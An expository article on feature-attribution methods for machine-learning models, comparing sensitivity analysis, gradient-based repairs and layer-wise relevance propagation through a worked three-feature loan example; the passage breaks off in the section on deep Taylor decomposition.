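# Sensitivity analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and quantitative input influence as feature-attribution methods

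## What a feature attribution claims

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model with a list of numbers, one for each input. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, an attribution assigns one number to the applicant's income, another to her age and another to her debts, and the size of each number should reflect how much that input contributed to the refusal. Feature attribution is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make complicated models understandable to people. Datta, Sen and Zick argue in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) that such numbers are useful because they can reveal discrimination, expose an error in the applicant's file, or identify something she could change to reverse the decision.

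Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate attributions, and four early ones differ in how they define a feature's relevance. Sensitivity analysis equates relevance with the local slope of the output; *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed it for single predictions of any classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides the output into shares and passes them back through the model to the inputs. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the complex one near the input in question and reports the simple model's weights. Quantitative input influence (Datta and colleagues,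 2016) replaces an input with a random value and measures the effect.

### Models, slopes and removals

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x1, x2, ..., xd), and returns a number, its score. A feature is one input to the model, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. A model that chooses among several classes computes a score for each class, and an attribution deals with one of those scores at a time. It can matter whether the attribution explains the raw score or a probability computed from it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used the raw score of a class because its probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes, can also rise when the other scores fall.

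An attribution concerns one prediction, whereas older measures rate how useful a feature is across a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues show the difference with a classifier that separates the iris species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal length and width matter most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* petals are too small for a *versicolor* and *virginica* petals are too large. Averaging over all flowers can cancel such opposite effects.

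Feature-attribution methods can give different results even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a feature has weight 5 and value 2, and 2 is also its average value in the data. Simonyan and colleagues measure importance by the size of the weight, which gives 5. Bach and colleagues use the weight times the value, which gives 10 (plus an equal share of the bias). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two schemes, one of which uses the weight times the distance from the average, which gives 0. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because anyone has made a mistake about the model.

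Neural networks add a further difficulty. A network consists of layers of units. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Because ReLU introduces kinks, no single weight per feature describes the network for every input.

Near one particular input, though, such a description does exist. The gradient of f at x lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. These slopes are the weights in a linear model, but in a network they vary from one input to the next. A single backward pass computes all of them.

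A cruder method is to remove a feature altogether. The feature's leave-one-out score is the output with the feature minus the output without it. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), did something similar with photographs. They covered part of an image and ran the classifier again to find which parts of the scene its output relied on.

Removing an input means replacing its value with another, called the baseline, because a function of ten inputs cannot run on nine. Common baselines are zero, the feature's average, a blurred copy of the image, or a distribution of values over which the output is averaged. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense without specifying what the input should have been instead.

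*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a small example to show that changing the baseline can change the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. The model multiplies two features, f = x1 × x2, and both equal 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. If the baseline is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, removing x1 changes nothing because it is already at its baseline, so x2 gets all the credit.

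### Three questions behind the word "relevance"

If an attribution gives income a high relevance, a reader could take this to mean at least three things: that the model's output depends on income, that income carries information about who repays, or that income causes people to repay.

The dependence reading concerns only the model. One changes an input, holds the others fixed, and observes the output to learn how the model causally depends on that input. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the algorithm. A clerk can type a lower income into the form without anybody earning less. Because the inputs cause the output by construction, measuring this dependence requires no theory of how incomes, ages and debts affect one another in society. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues define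 a local version, counterfactual model behaviour, as the model's outputs when one feature takes values within a chosen distance of its actual value. They tie it to two tasks that users care about: recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would help her more, and the search for spurious features, where an auditor wants to know whether the output reacts to small changes in a feature that should not affect it.

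A feature is informative if cases with different values of it tend to have different outcomes, whether or not the model uses it. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with a model whose inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. These two features are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so correlation cannot show which of them the model relies on. The difference may matter legally, since an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. A model can also depend on an uninformative feature. Zhou and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), consider a white border added to randomly chosen images. The border does not help predict the correct label, but a model's prediction could still depend on it.

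*ExplainerPFN*, a method from January 2026, is an extreme example of this difference. It estimates attributions from a dataset and the model's predictions, for people who cannot run the model on new inputs. *ExplainerPFN* acknowledges that without access to the model, only explanations that follow the structure of the data are possible. A better estimator would not remove this limit. If two inputs agree in every recorded case, more cases like these cannot show which one the model uses, so someone has to run the model on a case in which they differ.

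Causes in the world are a separate matter, but some users of explanations want to find them. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, list forming hypotheses about causal relationships between variables as one motive for explaining models, and note that this usually means solving the problem of causal discovery from observational data.

The literature often uses two categories where three would be clearer. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are "true to the model" from attributions that are "true to the data". They illustrate the need for the first kind with a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what the bank's model responds to. They illustrate the need for the second with cancer biology. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model on it and ranked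 the genes by two scoring schemes. The scheme that spreads credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than the scheme that credits only the genes in the model.

That result is useful to a biologist deciding what to test next. But "true to the data" here covers informative genes as well as causal ones, so a gene that is merely correlated with one of the 40 is also scored as important, and its score does not distinguish it from a causal gene. Researchers knew which genes were causal in the simulation, but they would not know this for a real tumour.

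Researchers appear to disagree about whether attributions are causal. Sarpong and Commey warn that most methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues hold that the step from inputs to output is already causal. Specifying what changes in the imagined intervention resolves much of the disagreement. If the clerk edits one field of the form, the model alone determines the new output. But if the applicant's income actually falls, her debts and address may change too, so predicting the new output also requires knowledge of the world.

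The main test for the four methods is whether their attributions reflect what the model causally depends on. An attribution describes a particular model *f*, whereas one could study what predicts or causes repayment with no model to explain. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that when the aim is to explain a model, a positive weight implies only that the feature is useful to that model. The test also sets a minimum standard without favouring any one definition of relevance. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, a related method, define attribution differently, but either would give an undeniably bad explanation if it highlighted features that the model completely ignores.

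### A loan decision with three inputs

A small invented model keeps the questions apart and is simple enough to check by hand. A lender's model looks at three yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a sufficient income (x1), whether she has a guarantor (x2), and whether she lives in a certain postcode (x3). Its score is

f = min(1, x1 + x2).

Either income or a guarantor alone gives the full score of 1. Having both adds nothing, because the minimum caps the sum. The postcode does not appear in the formula, so the model ignores it. A network with a single ReLU unit can compute the same function, since min(1, x1 + x2) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2).

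In the lender's data, income and guarantor behave like two independent flips of a fair coin. The postcode always equals income: everyone with a sufficient income lives in the postcode, and nobody else does. The applicant in question has all three features at 1. With zero as the baseline, removing features gives these outputs:

| Features removed | Values given to the model (x1, x2, x3) | Output |
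|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Income | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Guarantor | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Postcode | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Income and guarantor | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

All three leave-one-out scores are zero. This is correct for the postcode but badly misleading for income and the guarantor, because removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Either one is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal the influence of either. (In the product model above, the same method errs in the opposite direction. With a zero baseline, each of the two features scores 1, for a total of 2, although removing both lowers the output by only 1.) Datta and colleagues had cases like the loan in mind when they required a measure of influence to handle inputs that have little effect individually and a large effect together.

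The baseline matters here too. If a fresh coin flip replaces each missing feature, removing only income or only the guarantor still leaves the output at 1. Removing both now lowers it only to 3/4 on average, because three of the four possible results of two flips give an output of 1.

Three of the five rows describe people who do not exist in the data, because their values for income and postcode differ. The model still returns an output for them, and only these rows can show that the postcode has no effect on that output. In the recorded cases, the postcode looks as important as income because both split the applicants into the same two groups. Applicants inside the postcode have an average score of 1, and those outside it have an average of 1/2. If repayment follows the score, the postcode predicts repayment as well as income does. We cannot tell from the formula or the data whether a guarantor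 causes anyone to repay or whether people who can find a guarantor would have repaid anyway.

If an attribution is meant to measure causal dependence, we already know part of the right answer for this applicant. The postcode should get zero, and income and the guarantor should get equal, nonzero amounts. The amounts should be equal because the formula and the baseline treat the two features alike, and two zeros would hide the fact that the output falls when both are removed. How large the amounts should be depends on what one takes relevance to mean.

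## Sensitivity analysis and relevance as local slope

To score the features of a prediction f(x), sensitivity analysis takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature, written ∂f/∂xi, and keeps its size, as an absolute value or as a square:

Ri = |∂f/∂xi|  or  Ri = (∂f/∂xi)²

Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability of a class and keep the sign, so a positive slope means that increasing the feature would make that class more probable. For classifiers that return only a label, which has no useful slope, they fit a smooth probability model to the predicted labels and differentiate that model instead. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw score of an image class and drop the sign. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three slopes, and they keep the largest in absolute size. The resulting picture is called a saliency map. Its bright pixels are the ones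 that need the least change to affect the score the most.

Nudging the features one at a time would take an extra run of the model per feature, which is slow for an image with a hundred thousand pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, avoids this by computing all the slopes in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule from the output down. It starts at the output with a slope of 1. At each connection it multiplies the slope by the connection's weight, and at each unit it adds up the slopes arriving from above. A ReLU unit passes the slope on if its input was positive when the network made the prediction, and otherwise sets it to zero.

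The loan model is small enough that we can compute its slopes by hand. Its features take only the values 0 and 1, but the formula f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) also accepts values in between, so it has slopes. For an applicant with no income and no guarantor, the input to the ReLU unit is 1, where the ReLU has a slope of 1. Income and guarantor each enter the unit with a weight of −1, and the unit's output is also multiplied by −1, so each feature has a slope of 1. The postcode is not connected to the unit, so its slope is 0.

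### What the squared slopes add up to

The squared scores have a simple sum, the squared length of the gradient:

R1 + R2 + ... + Rd = ‖∇f(x)‖²

For f = 3x1 + 4x2, the sensitivity scores are the squared partial derivatives, 9 and 16, which add up to 25 whether the output is 0 or 70. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that sensitivity analysis explains how a function varies rather than its value. Applied to a car detector, it shows what would make an image more or less like a car, but a user may want to know what makes it a car.

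*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) shows in a short derivation that the squared slopes are the features' shares of a small fall in the output. In a tiny step from x in the direction in which f falls fastest, each feature changes in proportion to its own slope. The output then falls by δ(∂f/∂x1)² + δ(∂f/∂x2)² + ..., where δ sets the length of the step.

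Local slopes describe the output's sensitivity at one input, whereas global, variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the output's variance over a population of inputs among the features. Local slopes can also be combined into a global summary: *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) proposes averaging the squared derivatives over the training data to see what a network has learned overall.

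### The case for slopes

For a small change δ in one feature, with the others fixed,

f(x1, ..., xi + δ, ..., xd) − f(x) ≈ δ · ∂f/∂xi

and the error shrinks faster than δ does. In a ReLU network, which is made of linear pieces, the two sides are equal as long as the change stays within one piece. This is causal dependence of the model in the sense that matters here, and the slope gets it right without a baseline, a sample of data or a simplified copy of the model. A feature that the model ignores gets a slope of zero at every input. Slopes also have implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attribution, however differently their builders wired them.

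Baehrens and colleagues used slopes in drug discovery. They trained a classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, describing each compound by how often it contains each of 142 molecular fragments. When they ranked the fragments by average slope over 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten fragments that chemists already knew to be toxic were near the top, and five fragments known to reduce toxicity had a mean rank of 138. Epoxide groups generally make a molecule more mutagenic, but chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are an exception. The slopes reflected this difference, with positive values in nearly all non-steroids containing epoxides and values just below zero in nearly all steroids containing them.

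The result shows that the classifier had learned some real chemistry and that its slopes could reveal it, including a local exception that a global ranking would have hidden. The slopes are less informative about actual changes to a molecule, because the features are counts and a chemist can add only whole epoxide groups. Using the slope to predict the effect of adding one assumes that the slope stays roughly the same over that distance.

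Slopes also depend on units. Measuring income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds makes its slope a thousand times larger, though the model's decisions stay the same. Ranking features by slope is meaningful only if a one-unit change in one feature is comparable to a one-unit change in another, which is reasonable to assume for pixels but doubtful for income and age.

### Saturation

The loan applicant with all three features at 1 is well past the cap. Her income and guarantor add up to 2, so the ReLU unit receives −1, where its slope is 0, and every feature gets a relevance of 0. These zeros correctly describe small changes, since lowering her income a little would not lower her score. They fail to explain what her score depends on, because income and the guarantor get the same relevance as postcode, which is not in the formula.

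Leave-one-out scores fail for the same applicant because either feature can stand in for the other, but slopes can fail even with a single feature. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 its slope is 0, yet setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The slope is 0 because of saturation, which means the feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it make no difference. A zero slope is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

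Baehrens and colleagues knew of the problem. They describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle one belonging to a different class from its neighbours. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so all its slopes there are zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class. They turn to second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. These pick out the horizontal direction but don't show whether left or right matters more. Where the function is completely flat, as it is around the loan applicant, the second derivatives are zero too, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that the method then gives no meaningful explanation.

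### Noisy gradients

Saliency maps of deep networks often look speckled, with high scores scattered over pixels that have no visible connection to the object. One possible cause is that the slopes of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly from one input to the next. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) took networks with one input and 200 ReLU units per layer and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced values of that input. Neighbouring values had similar slopes in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot resembled white noise.

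The slope of the output with respect to the input is a sum over all the paths between them that run only through active units. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for any given input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then each layer halves the fraction of one input's active paths that the other shares, and the correlation between the two slopes falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. After ten layers it is below 0.001. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow this decline greatly when combined with suitable rescaling.

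The analysis applies to networks with random weights, before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. So it does not establish that the slopes of a trained classifier are noise. Even noisy slopes would be correct at the points where they were computed, but they would hold over such short distances that they would be of little use for predicting the effect of any change a person would care to make.

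In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that two models can behave almost identically but have very different slopes. They add a ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10.

### The same probabilities with different slopes

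Srinivas and Fleuret also have an objection that does not need ripples. A classifier usually turns its raw class scores f1, ..., fC into probabilities with the softmax function:

pi = exp(fi) / (exp(f1) + ... + exp(fC))

Adding the same term g(x) to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇fi to ∇fi + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

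Suppose the lender's model has an approval score of min(1, x1 + x2) and a refusal score that is always 0. The applicant's probability of approval is about 0.73. Adding 5·x3, where x3 is the postcode, to both scores changes no applicant's probabilities, but it raises the slope of the approval score with respect to the postcode from 0 to 5. The slopes for income and guarantor are 0 because their contribution is saturated, so a saliency map would show the postcode as the only relevant feature. The slope is accurate for the raw score, which now depends on the postcode, even though the decision still does not depend on it.

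*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The alteration badly distorted heatmaps computed from the raw scores but did not change those computed from the probabilities. Someone could make the same kind of alteration to mislead an auditor.

Differentiating the probability, or the difference between two class scores, avoids the problem because g cancels in both. But probabilities bring back saturation, since when a classifier is nearly certain, its probability is almost flat and the slopes are close to zero. Probabilities also depend on the other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores.

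If score gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they often trace the outline of the object in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the raw scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so their gradients point towards a more typical image of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and strengthened this implicit image model in one network and weakened it in another. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured an ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images. The ordinary network was more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the strengthened network's gradients than when they were chosen using its own.

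That is evidence against the idea that a network's slopes are the best guide to what it relies on, at least for changes as large as blanking out pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on score gradients.

### Smoothing, multiplying and integrating

Researchers have proposed several repairs, and Nielsen and colleagues collect the formulas. SmoothGrad deals with noise by averaging the attribution over n copies of the input, each with random noise added:

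Ri = (1/n) · [Ai(x + ε1) + ... + Ai(x + εn)]

Here Ai is the original saliency score, and each ε is drawn from a normal distribution with spread σ. The average describes a neighbourhood instead of a point, and the user must choose the neighbourhood's width.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives scores that approximate the features' contributions to f(x) − f(0), so the baseline is zero. For a ReLU network without biases, the scores sum to exactly f(x), as Montavon and colleagues show, and one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores. The multiplication also removes the dependence on units, because the slope and the value change by opposite factors, but it makes the scores depend on where zero lies on the scale. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares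 two networks for handwritten digits that give the same outputs, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps.

Integrated gradients addresses saturation. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

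Ri = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output minus the output at the baseline. For the loan applicant and a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points (α, α, α). The slope with respect to income is 1 until α reaches 1/2, where the cap takes effect, and 0 after that. Income and the guarantor each get a score of 1/2.

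| Method | Income | Guarantor | Postcode | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 | Width of the noise |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | Width of the noise |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Where zero lies on each scale |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Baseline |
| Integrated gradients, average baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |

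The last row uses the average applicant, with every feature at 1/2, as the baseline. Her income and guarantor add up to 1, which already earns the full score, so the whole path lies on the flat part and there is no change in score to explain. Integrated gradients can therefore solve the saturation problem only with a baseline below the cap. None of the repairs removes the softmax problem when applied to raw scores. With 5·x3 added to both of the lender's scores and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give the postcode an attribution of 5.

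### A test against known equations

For most models nobody knows what the right attribution would be. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a preprint from August 2026, get around this with the Lorenz-63 system, a classic model of chaos with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its trajectories trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. Nearby trajectories on the same wing stay together for a while, but between the wings, a tiny difference can determine which wing a trajectory enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999 on unseen data).

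Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate the slopes of the true forecast with respect to the starting state without using the network. They built three references from these slopes: the slopes themselves, the slopes multiplied by the state, and the slopes integrated along a path from a baseline. At 500 points, they compared these references with seven methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, three versions of relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and exact Shapley values (a feature's average marginal effect over all orders in which features can be added).

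The methods fell into three groups, each closest to a different reference. Score magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for one relevance-propagation rule, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference. Plain gradients and the gradient-times-input group were nearly uncorrelated when signs were included.

Sensitivity measured where a small error in the starting state would do the most damage to the forecast. Its scores were low on the wings and peaked between them, with y the most important variable, then x, and z far behind. Weather forecasters have long computed the same kind of slope from their physical models, for instance to decide where extra observations would be most useful. Gradient times input gave x and y little credit between the wings because both are near zero there. As an attribution method, it measures how much each variable's present value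 contributes to the forecast relative to a reference state, which a slope alone does not show. This contribution depends on the reference chosen. When Higgs and colleagues moved the baseline for integrated gradients from the average state to the far edge of one wing, the pattern of importance changed markedly.

Some of this grouping follows from the design, since each reference uses the formula of the method it matches, with physical slopes in place of the network's. It is more informative that the network's slopes agreed least with the physics on the wings, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. Plain gradients give the network's slopes exactly, so the mismatch there arose because the network had learned the wrong slopes.

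The same thing happens in larger systems, which have no exact reference. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Tian and colleagues of the slopes of GraphCast, an AI weather model, with those of a conventional physical model. GraphCast's slopes were numerically exact, but they overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

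## Layer-wise relevance propagation and relevance as a share of the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains the value of an output instead of its slope. If an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 8 for "cat", LRP divides the 8 among the pixels. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose score is positive when it detects the object, negative when it does not, and zero when it is most uncertain. They ask how much each pixel contributes to moving the score away from zero. Positive relevance is evidence that the object is present, and negative relevance is evidence against it. They argue that slopes cannot measure this, partly because a slope does not reliably point towards the nearest input with a score of zero.

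*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gives high scores to patches of empty street where adding something like a motorbike would raise the scooter score, while LRP highlights the scooter.

### The basic rule

Like backpropagation, LRP makes one backward pass through the network, but it passes down shares of the output instead of gradients. The output unit starts with a relevance of f(x). Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it.

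Let ai be the output of unit i and wij the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above. Unit i contributes zij = ai · wij to unit j, which adds up its contributions and its bias bj to get zj. If unit j simply output this sum, the contributions would be the obvious shares. A ReLU unit changes the sum, but it never reverses the order of two sums and it turns zero into zero. Bach and colleagues therefore consider the contributions a sensible guide to each input's part in the result, and divide the relevance in the same proportions:

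Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

Here Ri←j is the relevance that unit i receives from unit j. The total relevance of unit i, Ri, is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

The shares that unit j passes down add up to Rj · (1 − bj/zj). Without biases, this sum is Rj, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output, a property called conservation. A bias receives its own share, which Bach and colleagues let the user redistribute over the inputs. A ReLU network without biases outputs zero when its input is zero, so conservation also gives completeness with a baseline of zero.

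Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation alone does not make an attribution meaningful. If relevance is split in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, a unit with a relevance of 2 and inputs contributing 3 and −1 gives them 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second input counts as evidence in favour even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, which leaves room for many rules.

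### Variants of the rule

The following table applies six rules to that unit. Its two inputs both equal 1, their weights are 3 and −1, it has no bias, and its output and relevance are both 2.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
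| Squared weights | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

The epsilon rule deals with contributions that almost cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives 10 and −9.9, which add up to 0.1. The basic rule would pass down 100 and −99. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding a constant with the same sign as zj:

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε · sign(zj)) · Rj

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5. They add up to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half the relevance. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

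The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, where zij⁺ is zij if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Ri←j = (zij + γ · zij⁺) / Σk (zkj + γ · zkj⁺) · Rj

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, say the γ rule is meant to reduce noise in the attributions. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less.

The alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately. With zij⁻ for the negative part of a contribution, it is

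Ri←j = (α · zij⁺ / Σk zkj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / Σk zkj⁻) · Rj, with α − β = 1

The user chooses α and β to set how much evidence against a class counts. Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 produce sharp heatmaps that still show contradicting evidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions receive no relevance. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) notes that the gamma rule approaches the α = 1, β = 0 rule as γ grows.

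The input layer may need its own rule because inputs, unlike the outputs of ReLU units, can be negative. Also, if a black pixel has a value of zero, the basic rule gives it no relevance, even if its blackness mattered. The squared-weights rule ignores the input's value and divides relevance in proportion to wij². Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, report that its developers suggested it for inputs that can take any real value, and suggested the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 for inputs that cannot be negative.

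Users often combine rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, uses the epsilon rule for the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Two people who choose different rules can therefore get different heatmaps for the same prediction, even if both apply LRP correctly.

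### Why the basic rule gives gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that every unit in some layer has a relevance equal to its output times the slope of f with respect to that output:

Rj = aj · ∂f/∂aj

This holds for the output unit, where the relevance is f and the slope is 1. An active ReLU unit outputs exactly the sum it receives, so aj = zj, and the share it passes to unit i simplifies:

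(zij / zj) · aj · ∂f/∂aj = ai · wij · ∂f/∂aj

An inactive unit has an output of zero, so it has no relevance to pass on. The relevance that unit i receives from the active units adds up to ai times the sum of wij · ∂f/∂aj. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂ai. The relationship therefore holds in the layer below, and in every layer down to the features, where Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi.

As ε approaches zero, the epsilon rule approaches the same result. So although Bach and colleagues wanted to explain the output's value rather than its slope, their simplest rule computes its score from the slope and also misses the contributions of features whose effect has saturated.

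### The loan decision in two networks

The loan example shows what the other rules can gain, and what they lose. One way to build the lender's model is with two ReLU units:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

For the applicant with all three features at 1, the units output 2 and 1, so the score is 1.

The basic rule gives the first unit a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of −1. The first passes 1 each to income and the guarantor. The second receives 1 from each of them and −1 from its bias, so it passes −1 to each and 1 to the bias. Relevance is conserved, but income and the guarantor each end up with 0, and the bias gets the whole score of 1. Redistributing the bias's share can make the attribution worse. If we divide it equally among the three features, the postcode gets 1/3, although the model ignores the postcode.

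The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 does much better. Only the first unit contributes positively to the score, so the rule assigns it the full relevance of 1, then splits that equally between income and the guarantor, which get 1/2 each. The postcode gets 0. Integrated gradients gave the same scores with a baseline of zero.

The earlier version of the model has only one ReLU unit:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

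For the same applicant, the unit receives −1 and outputs 0. Her score of 1 comes entirely from the output unit's bias, so no relevance reaches the features. Income and the guarantor each get 0 under the same rule that earlier gave them 1/2 each.

The two formulas give the same output for every applicant, and for all other non-negative feature values, but the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives them different attributions. The rule therefore lacks implementation invariance, which plain slopes have. The basic rule also has this property for ReLU networks, because there it equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function. However, it assigned zero relevance to income and the guarantor in both networks.

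This matters if relevance is supposed to measure causal dependence. Both networks compute the same function, so editing the applicant's income changes their outputs by the same amount, and at most one of the two attributions can measure that change correctly. A defender of LRP could reply that it describes how a particular network arrives at its output, and that another network may arrive there differently. That description is reasonable to want, for instance when debugging the network, but it is less useful to the applicant, because the lender's programmers could change her explanation without changing any decision.

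### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules from calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at another point, x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σi ∂f/∂xi(x̃) · (xi − x̃i)

If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is a root point, and the remaining terms divide f(x) among the features. The root point thus serves as a baseline. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* describes a good root point as one that removes the object from the picture, so the explanation covers the whole object but not the trees and sky around it.

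Suitable roots are hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near the original image can find a root that a person cannot tell apart from the original. Moving in a straight line towards an image of another class will probably produce an image unlike any natural one.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one unit at a time. Samek and colleagues explain the derivation for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0:

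1. Assume that a unit's relevance is its output times a positive constant, Rj = aj · cj. Relevance is then itself the output of a ReLU unit, with weights wij · cj and bias bj · cj.
2. Starting from the unit's actual inputs, shrink those with positive weights towards zero until its relevance has almost vanished. This is the root point.
3. Multiply each input's change by its slope at the root point. The results are the shares that the rule assigns.
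4. Each input's total relevance is now its own value times a factor that hardly depends on that value. Treat this factor as a constant and repeat the procedure one layer down.

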